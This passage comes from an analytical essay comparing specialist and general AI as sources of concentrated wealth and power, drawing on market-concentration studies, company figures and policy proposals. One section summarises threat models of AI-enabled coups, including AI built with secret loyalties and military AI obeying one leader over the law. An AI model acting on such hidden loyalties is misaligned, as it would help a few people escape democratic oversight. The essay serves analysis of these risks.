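where α is the importance of labour in production and m is the *markup*, the price divided by the cost of making one more unit. If α is 0.75, a firm with a markup of 1.25 pays out 60 per cent to workers, and a more productive firm with a markup of 1.5 pays out 50 per cent. If the more productive firm grows from 20 to 40 per cent of the industry, the industry's labour share falls from 58 to 56 per cent, although neither firm has changed how it treats its workers. Autor and colleagues found that most of the real decline came from shifts of this kind between firms.

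Autor and colleagues also found that productivity and innovation grew faster in the industries that were becoming more concentrated. Trends in Europe were similar, even though European competition authorities had been tougher on large firms. Both findings suggest that weak enforcement isn't the main cause of rising concentration, although Autor and colleagues consider their test of the alternatives only partial.

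Exclusive software fits both this account and Bessen's. A firm can be the most efficient in its industry because it has a tool it refuses to share. Customers then gain from its lower costs, but they might gain more if its rivals had the tool too. Autor and colleagues give Walmart's inventory technology as an example of an investment that smaller competitors probably couldn't match. Customers' gain depends on how much of the saving reaches them. The average markup has risen, which suggests that the leading firms keep a good part of the saving.

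The AI results are harder to reconcile with the efficiency explanation, since Babina and colleagues found no productivity gain. However, they measured productivity by revenue, which can hide an improvement. If a firm produces 10 per cent more per worker and cuts its prices by about 9 per cent, its revenue per worker stays the same while its customers are better off.

### Has the link with AI disappeared?

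Newer data give less cause for concern about market shares. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) repeats the industry comparison using job advertisements and extends it to 2025. The table shows the changes associated with one standard deviation higher growth in AI jobs.

| Study | Period | Industries | Top firm's share (percentage points) | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
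| Babina and colleagues | 2010–2018 | 275 | +1.4 to +2.2 | Not given |
| Firooz and colleagues | 2010–2018 | 88 | +8.1 | +5 per cent |
| Firooz and colleagues | 2019–2025 | 86 | +0.1 (not significant) | +4 per cent |

For the earlier period, the two studies found effects in the same direction, but their sizes differ by a factor of about four to six. Firooz and colleagues left out industries with fewer than five listed firms and weighted the rest differently, so the result evidently depends heavily on such choices. Their estimate for the later period has a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way, which rules out another effect of 8 points but not one of the size Babina and colleagues found.

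Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which adopting AI has a fixed cost. At first only large firms pay it, and cheaper AI helps them grow. As AI gets cheaper still, smaller firms adopt it and win back customers. In the model, concentration peaks when about 15 per cent of firms use AI. About 18 per cent of US businesses used it in the winter of 2025–26, so the model predicts that concentration will now fall.

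That forecast is unreliable. The calibrated model has 15.2 per cent of firms using AI, almost exactly at the peak, so a small error could reverse the prediction. More importantly, any firm in the model can buy AI by paying a fixed cost. Exclusive systems aren't for sale, so the mechanism that lets small firms catch up doesn't apply to them.

The meaning of the measure may also have changed. Firooz and colleagues count job advertisements that mention terms related to generative AI, and many more employers had reason to use such terms after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A firm that advertised for a machine-learning specialist in 2012 was probably building something, while a firm that mentions AI in a 2025 advertisement may only want staff who can work with a chatbot.

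Other research gives some support to the idea that newer AI helps firms that are behind. *Is it AI or data that drives firm market power?* (Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes, 2026) predicts that better computing mostly helps firms with a lot of data. An earlier version adds that firms with little AI can compete if they have access to data someone else has already processed. Firooz and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that concentration rose after Amazon began renting out cheap computing power, but fell after the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

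Large firms are still the first to buy general AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied which US listed companies adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT for large organisations. Companies in the top 5 per cent by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely to adopt it, or 11.3 points when compared within their own industry. But the larger adopters used it less per employee, so counting adopters overstates their lead.

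*The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration*, by Lu, Phillips and Yang, found that in China cloud computing brought more new firms into the industries that depend on it, while AI had no effect on entry and made existing firms less likely to close. Larger firms benefited from AI. An industry can therefore become harder to enter even when no firm drives out a competitor.

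The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) distinguishes firms that use AI from those that develop it. Using non-generative AI was not associated with a significant increase in market power. But sales were more concentrated where AI innovation was more concentrated, and markups grew faster at firms with AI patents. This pattern is consistent with owning the technology mattering more than using it, although patents are public, so patent data omit the most secret systems.

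### A rise of four percentage points

Suppose the top four firms in a market have shares of 15, 12, 8 and 5 per cent, and 30 smaller firms have 2 per cent each. The two largest firms then introduce better private software and grow to 18 and 13 per cent. The top four firms' combined share rises from 40 to 44 per cent.

The concentration figures would be the same whether the software lets the leading firms cut prices by 2 per cent or they use their stronger position to raise prices by 2 per cent. A household that spends 500 dollars a year on the product would save or lose 10 dollars, which it might not notice.

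The leaders have taken 400 million dollars of sales from the 30 smaller firms, or about 13 million from each. A firm with sales of 200 million and a profit of 20 million loses only 7 per cent of its sales. But if it saves 60 cents in costs for each dollar of lost sales, its profit falls by about 5 million, more than a quarter. It then has less money to develop its own software.

A competition authority would probably do nothing. The HHI rises from 578 to about 687, still far below the 1,000 at which US authorities begin to call a market moderately concentrated. There has been no merger to review, and winning customers with better software is legal. The authority would have reason to look more closely if the same two firms kept gaining market share for ten years or began buying the rivals closest to matching them.

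### National shares and local choice

The market in this example is a single national one, but many people can choose only among nearby businesses. If ten towns of equal size each have one shop, each shop has a tenth of national sales and the national HHI is 1,000. A chain then opens a branch in every town and takes half the business. The national index rises to 2,750, while the index within each town falls from 10,000 to 5,000. Customers in each town can now choose between two shops, even though national concentration is much higher.

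Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter found in 2021 that concentration had risen nationally but fallen locally in much of the US economy since 1990. Local figures matter less for shares, medicines and chips, which firms sell across whole countries or the world. For those products, even national figures can be too narrow because they leave out foreign competitors.

### What counts as AI investment

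Survey estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, cites research in which 7 per cent of US firms said they used AI to produce goods or services, and 17 per cent said they used it in any business function. Estimates also depend on whether one counts firms or workers. The 18 per cent of businesses that used AI last winter employed about 32 per cent of workers, so the average adopter was about twice as large as the average non-adopter.

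Counting AI staff or job advertisements avoids some of these problems but creates others. A company that buys an excellent system may need no AI specialists, and one that hires dozens may only be connecting purchased software to its databases. A trading firm with 50 outstanding researchers can look less committed to AI than a bank with 500 ordinary ones.

Castellacci reviewed 44 recent studies and found only six that compare AI that a firm built with AI that it bought. One of the six, a study of French firms, found that those that developed their own AI were more productive, even after adjusting for better firms being more likely to use AI. For firms that bought AI, the advantage disappeared after this adjustment.

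The French result is the closest these statistics come to measuring exclusive systems, but a tool built in-house isn't necessarily better than one rivals can buy. A firm may build an ordinary chatbot because it doesn't want to send customers' data to a supplier. A firm can also gain something its rivals lack by connecting a bought tool to records they can't buy. The consulting firm KPMG gave a commercial assistant from the software company SAP access to 200,000 pages of its own records on moving clients to new systems, and coding errors fell by half. Castellacci proposes that statisticians record each use of AI separately, including who built it and whether competitors already have something similar.

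Even that would miss many of the owners discussed in earlier sections. Jane Street, Citadel Securities, Renaissance Technologies and Isomorphic Labs are not listed companies, so they are not in Babina and colleagues' main sample. Google belongs to the technology sector, which they excluded.

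## Arguments and figures comparing specialist systems with general AI

Industry statistics can't yet show whether general AI concentrates wealth and power more than specialist systems do, because the leading sellers of general AI have only recently become large. The comparison depends on recent company figures, a few events from 2026, and arguments about systems that nobody has built.

### The owners' size today

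The table compares the two largest sellers of general AI with owners of specialist systems. It uses a round figure of 100 trillion dollars a year for world output, as Aguirre (2025) does in *Keep the Future Human*. The International Monetary Fund's estimate is closer to 120 trillion, which would make each share about a sixth smaller.

| Owner | Main business | Revenue a year (billion dollars) | Per cent of world output | Market value (billion dollars) | Per cent of a year's world output |
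|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General AI | 81 | 0.08 | 1,300 to 1,750 | 1.3 to 1.75 |
| OpenAI | General AI | 50 | 0.05 | 1,250 | 1.25 |
| Jane Street | Trading | 39.6 | 0.04 | Not publicly traded | – |
| Citadel Securities | Trading | About 12 | 0.01 | Not publicly traded | – |
| Isomorphic Labs | Drug design | Not disclosed | – | Not disclosed | – |

The trading firms' figures are for 2025. The AI companies' figures, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) and *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), are annualised, meaning they extend recent sales to a full year. OpenAI's value is the one at which it is raising money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

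Anthropic's value is uncertain even though its shares now trade publicly. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, valued the company at $1.3 trillion at the end of that day, 19 November 2026, while ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gave a higher figure. Both used a price of about 97 dollars a share, so they must have counted different numbers of shares, roughly 13 billion and 18 billion. The higher count may include shares that employees can still acquire.

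General AI has only a modest lead in revenue, since Anthropic sells about twice as much a year as Jane Street took in during 2025. But Jane Street keeps far more of its revenue. It made 10.3 billion dollars in profit in the first quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's cash flow for the whole first half was 3.9 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Profit and cash flow are different measures, but the gap is large.

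Anthropic also has 900.9 billion dollars of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. That is more than 100 billion dollars a year, which exceeds its current sales. Much of the money that customers pay for general AI will therefore go to the owners of chips and data centres.

Companies like Jane Street and Anthropic don't need many employees. Jane Street's revenue is $11 million per employee, and Anthropic would need about 7,200 employees for its own figure to fall that low. Amazon has about 1.5 million employees and brings in roughly $500,000 per employee.

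80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about twelvefold to reach that level. It grew nearly that much in the past year, from just under 7 billion dollars in October 2025, but the growth has slowed. OpenAI's annualised revenue didn't rise between the end of September and the end of November.

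Investors don't seem to expect Anthropic to dominate the world economy. A company that made a profit of a trillion dollars a year, or 1 per cent of world output, for ever would be worth 20 trillion dollars at a 5 per cent discount rate. A price of 1.75 trillion dollars implies at most a 9 per cent chance of that outcome, or 14 per cent if the profits began in ten years. Investors could be wrong, or they could expect governments to take most of such a profit.

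### Many small advances or a few large ones

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one group could get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected AI to improve through many small innovations, which different groups would make, sell and copy. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights would matter most, and that an AI able to improve its own design could get far ahead before anyone copied it.

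The more steps a capability requires, the smaller the average gap between equally good firms developing it. For example, two such firms might each take ten years on average to develop a capability. If it requires a single breakthrough, which is equally likely to come at any moment, the average gap between them is ten years. If it requires 100 such steps, good and bad luck largely cancel out and the average gap is a little over a year. With 10,000 steps it is about six weeks, and copying would shorten it further.

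Yudkowsky's argument also concerns how much a firm can do with a six-week lead. Such a lead puts the first firm 8 per cent ahead if AI doubles in ability once a year, but makes it 2.6 times as capable as its rival if self-improving AI doubles every month.

In October 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself and soon beat the version that had defeated a world champion. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his view, because a fairly simple method had overtaken decades of human knowledge about the game. Hanson replied that success at one narrow task is weak evidence of how hard it is to build a system with broad abilities. DeepMind had published the method, and Facebook released a strong open program based on it less than seven months later.

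The record since then looks more like what Hanson expected. In drug design, open models took between 5 and 25 months to match parts of AlphaFold 3. In general AI, OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024 without disclosing the method. DeepSeek, funded by a Chinese trading firm, released a comparable model four months later. Neither case tests what happens once AI does most AI research, the situation Yudkowsky had in mind.

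In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, expected many AI services, each for a bounded task, rather than one all-purpose system. Some of these services would develop new ones, and together they could do any kind of work. The leading companies have instead built large general models and adapted them to particular tasks, although they often connect these models to specialist tools, much as Drexler described. Even if AI did consist of many services, one company could own them all, or own the service that builds the rest.

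### Replacing paid work in many occupations at once

A specialist system can replace people at one kind of work, but many of those people can then move to other work. Aguirre expects AI that is autonomous, general and highly intelligent to remove that option. He believes the companies building it hope to capture a large part of what the world now pays for labour.

General AI could earn its owner far more than any specialist system could. Workers receive a little over half of world output, according to the International Labour Organization, or about 52 trillion dollars using the round figure for output above. A company that did a tenth of their work at half the present cost would take in 2.6 trillion dollars a year, about 66 times Jane Street's revenue in 2025.

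This assumes that no rival can offer the same service; otherwise, most of the saving would go to customers. There are already signs of price competition. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery in 2026 partly to aggressive price cuts, while Anthropic's growth was slowing.

Competition between AI companies wouldn't protect workers. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that AI companies' market power depends on how cheaply rivals can catch up with the best models, but workers' loss of bargaining power does not. Cheap AI from ten companies would replace workers at least as well as expensive AI from one. The gains could then go to everyone who owns land, factories or shares, and the concentration of wealth would depend on how widely people own them.

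In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues object to the aim of replacing people with AI. They argue that it tends to concentrate power and resources in an engineering elite, and they prefer AI that helps people work together. Their objection also applies to a specialist system built to replace, say, radiologists. With general AI, more occupations lose their bargaining power at the same time.

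Aguirre proposes building "Tool AI" and stopping short of general superintelligence. Tool AI includes more than specialist systems. It also covers general systems of roughly human ability and combinations of many narrow parts under human control. An owner with exclusive use of a good enough combination could still replace many kinds of workers. His proposed limits on computing power would also do little to restrict systems such as OpenDDE, the antibody model that cost less than a million dollars to train. His plan would therefore prevent the most extreme concentration he fears but would not affect most of the exclusive systems in use today.

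### Speeding up AI research

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. 80,000 Hours writes that the first company to automate AI research could improve its systems faster than anyone else, then use the better systems to improve faster still. If its initial lead or the acceleration were large enough, the others might never catch up. But the acceleration could also fizzle out, giving them time to catch up.

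Trading and drug-design systems have no equivalent feedback loop. Their profits can pay for more computers and staff, but predicting share prices more accurately doesn't help anyone design a better forecasting system. Chip-design tools have helped improve AI, but only slightly so far.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the prospect of automated AI research seriously but think that most tests exaggerate how close it is. The tests mainly use tasks whose answers a computer can check, and AI has improved fastest on those. When the researchers had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. A company could therefore automate a good deal of AI research, including making training code faster, and still depend on a few people's judgement for work that a computer can't check, such as deciding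 which research question to pursue.

A system that only did AI research would be a specialist system, but it could produce general AI. Its owner could keep it private, as trading firms do with their software, and sell only the models it designed, in which case the most important exclusive system in the world might be a specialist one.

### Combining advantages from many fields

Suppose a product goes through five stages, from design to sales, and a specialist tool makes its owner 20 per cent more efficient at one of them. If each stage builds on the previous one, a company with such a tool for every stage could be about 2.5 times as efficient as its rivals (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5). Five companies with one tool each would have a much smaller advantage unless they worked together.

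General AI makes such a combination easier because one model can work on every stage, but a rich company can also assemble it from specialist systems. Google and its sister companies already have AlphaFold, IsoDDE, AlphaChip and leading weather models. These systems have not made Google dominant in medicines or energy trading, which also require trials, licences and traders.

General AI also attracts many more customers than specialist systems do. Carvalho expects AI to become essential to most kinds of thinking work and to sell worldwide, so a few companies could control much of the world's supply of cognitive labour. These companies could then harm a firm, or a whole country, by cutting off its access. The three suppliers of chip-design software have that kind of power over only one industry.

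Control of such a company can be much more concentrated than ownership of its shares. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. The founders and employees together can overrule the independent trust that otherwise elects most of the board. Anthropic offered 980 million shares to the public, about 5 per cent of the total on the higher count.

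### Power that needs fewer people

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2021 that economic inequality is dangerous mainly where it helps a small group hold power indefinitely, because poor people can press for a share of the new wealth as long as they keep their political rights. Ngo also thought that past reforms owed more to moral concern among the powerful, backed by public opinion, than to the strength of the people they helped. For example, Britain ended its slave trade at great cost to itself.

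The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson read that history differently, arguing in 2000 that elites in nineteenth-century Europe extended the vote because they feared revolution. If they are right, people who can no longer strike or revolt effectively would have much less protection than Ngo's argument implies.

Rose Hadshar points out in the 80,000 Hours profile that rulers and companies need many people to carry out their plans. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. Anyone who needs that many workers has to persuade them that the work is at least acceptable, but the owner of an AI workforce doesn't. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, governments would also lose a financial reason to keep citizens healthy and educated.

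*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, examines the extreme case of concentrated power. It describes three dangers: military AI that obeys one leader instead of the law, AI with a secret loyalty built in by its makers, and exclusive access to AI abilities such as hacking or weapons design. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed after an elite KGB unit refused an order to storm the Russian parliament, which obedient machines would have followed.

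Specialist systems can already reduce the number of people a ruler needs. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in 2023 that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. But police officers still had to act on what the cameras showed. A ruler would need something much closer to general AI, along with robots, to replace the officers, their commanders and the officials who run the country. A legislature could prevent that replacement by refusing to put AI in command of weapons. The third danger on the list needs general AI the least, because a superhuman hacking system might be enough.

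### How institutions limit the speed

Kapoor and two colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of them published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were also transformative. In medicine, where clinical trials are the bottleneck, the three researchers want to study how regulators could make testing faster.

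If they are right, an owner of general AI couldn't take over the economy in a few months, and voters and legislators would have time to respond. Slow adoption also gives rivals time to build something similar, though this helps them less in drug design, because patents can outlast a head start.

Trading is an exception to their argument, since a firm can use a better forecast the same day. Institutions therefore do least to slow trading systems, the kind of specialist system that has produced the largest fortunes so far. Anthropic's sales also suggest that businesses can adopt general AI quickly for some purposes, although buying it is much easier than reorganising work around it.

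### The channels compared

The first five rows of the table list the channels open to any owner of an exclusive system, and the last four list those associated with general AI in the arguments above.

| Channel | Is a specialist system enough? | What general AI adds | An observation that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit at others' expense | Yes | More markets to trade in, but other traders can still lose only so much | Medallion made about 100 billion dollars in 31 years, but the fund stayed small |
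| Head start in products | Yes | Leads in many fields at once, but also help for rivals | Open models matched parts of AlphaFold 3 after 5 to 25 months |
| Data loop | Yes, usually within one field | One model can learn from many kinds of work | Data from earlier experiments made RUBY's predictions more accurate within the same projects |
| Refusal of access | Yes, where switching is hard | Customers depend on one supplier for many tasks | The US restricted sales of chip-design software to China for 40 days |
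| Conversion of money into influence | Yes | Probably larger fortunes | Two owners of trading firms gave about 210 million dollars in the 2024 US elections |
| Replacing labour across the economy | No, only one kind of work at a time | Nearly the whole effect | In the bottleneck model, unlimited free software makes the US only about 2 per cent richer |
| Speeding up AI research | In part, through chips and code, unless the speciality is AI research itself | Work on every stage of research | AI saved 1 per cent of Gemini's training time; reviewers rejected AI agents' papers |
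| Combining advantages from many fields | Only if one owner collects several systems | One model covers many fields | Google has leading systems in several fields but dominates neither medicines nor energy trading |
| Ruling with fewer people's cooperation | In part, through surveillance and weapons | Planning, administration and command | Facial recognition reduced unrest in China, but police still had to act |

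The evidence is strongest for the first five rows, where owners have already made money or exercised influence. The last four could have much larger effects, but the evidence for them comes from small or early cases.

### Shorter head starts and private abilities

General AI can help outsiders match specialists. Attempts to break RSA, a widely used form of encryption, are a clear example. RSA works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy for computers, but working out the primes from the result is very hard for them. The record for the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had stood at 829 bits since 2020.

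Two people beat this record in September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number, on 3 September with the company's AI agent, Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, an 896-bit number, on 19 September with Claude. Factoring the second number takes about 2.6 times as much computing as factoring the first, by the usual estimate for the best public method. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips.

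The case shows that a record that stood for six years can be broken twice in one month once general agents can do the specialist programming. The 16 days don't measure how long copying takes, since Weis may have begun before Lu announced the result. Both men worked at AI companies and could use idle machines. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of data-centre chips could now break 1,024-bit keys, so computing power is now the scarce asset.

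A similar agent could help a university rebuild a closed drug-design model or a small fund improve its trading software. It would help much less against an owner whose lead depends on private data.

General AI can also give its owner specialist abilities that nobody else has. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results that an unreleased Claude model had found, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The papers concern lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions and is meant to withstand quantum computers. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

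The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems with a special structure. A panel of cryptographers found that it doesn't break the main US standards, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Running it would also require a large quantum computer, which no one is known to have.

Until Anthropic published, it knew things about the weaknesses of these systems that its rivals and most governments presumably did not. A different owner could have kept a more damaging result secret, sold it to an intelligence agency, or used it. Outsiders would find such an ability even harder to detect than a secret trading system, because the company's public products reveal little about what its private model can do. The owner's head start would last until a rival built a comparable general model or found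 the same result independently.

### Government control over access

The owner of a general model may not control who can use it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

An executive order that month had called for a voluntary arrangement in which companies give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is still a licensing system in practice.

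As with the restriction on chip-design software, the state overrode the owner. This limits what an AI company can do with its position, but it moves influence to a few officials instead of spreading it. A government can also make a model more exclusive by stopping sales but letting the owner keep using it, since the owner then has an advantage that paying customers have lost.

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. The withdrawal is only weak evidence against this, because it was short and customers could use other companies' models. An order that covered every leading company for a year would be much stronger evidence.

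Governments have less control over access to a private trading system, since it has no customers to cut off. They have to regulate its use, as India's market regulator did when it temporarily barred Jane Street from trading.

### Proposals for sharing money and access

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 that AI companies sign a *windfall clause*, a promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The share would rise as a company's profit grew relative to world output. Under one possible schedule, a company would give nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of the portion between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and 20 per cent of the portion between 1 and 10 per cent. If world output were 100 trillion dollars, a company with a profit of 2 trillion would give away 209 billion, or about 25 dollars for each person on Earth.

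Jane Street would owe nothing under this schedule, even if every quarter were as profitable as the first quarter of 2026. A lower threshold would cover it, but also many ordinary large companies. A company could avoid paying by shifting its profits to affiliates or spending them on more computers, and one that had become powerful enough might refuse to pay. Companies that signed would have less to reinvest than rivals that didn't.

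The chapter on alternatives in Keep The Future Human suggests that governments tax AI companies and put part of the money into a fund that owns their shares and pays dividends to the public. A 5 per cent stake in Anthropic would be worth up to 87.5 billion dollars, about 260 dollars for each American. If the stake paid 5 per cent a year, each would receive about 13 dollars annually. The dividend would matter only if the companies grew enormously, which is the situation the fund is meant for. A government that depended on the dividends might then be reluctant to regulate the companies. The fund also couldn't buy shares in Jane Street or Renaissance unless their owners agreed to sell.

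The same chapter proposes that AI companies pay the people whose data they use. If Anthropic paid a tenth of its revenue to a billion people, each would get about 8 dollars a year. The idea may suit specialist systems better because they often depend on fewer contributors, who are easier to identify. Paying 1 billion dollars a year for the Protein Data Bank's 250,000 structures would come to 4,000 dollars per structure. But universities and small companies, which rely on free data to compete with the largest owners, would also have to pay.

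Publishing models would share the capability itself. *Keep The Future Human* objects that users can remove an open model's safety measures. It also doubts that openness would do much to limit concentration, since a few companies still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. Drug design gives more reason for optimism, because open models there have repeatedly caught up with closed ones on at least some tasks.

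80,000 Hours recommends sharing the best capabilities widely where this is safe and, where it isn't, giving access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. This would make it harder for one company to keep a dangerous capability to itself. The main risk is that stronger government oversight of AI companies could also make it easier for officials to seize power.
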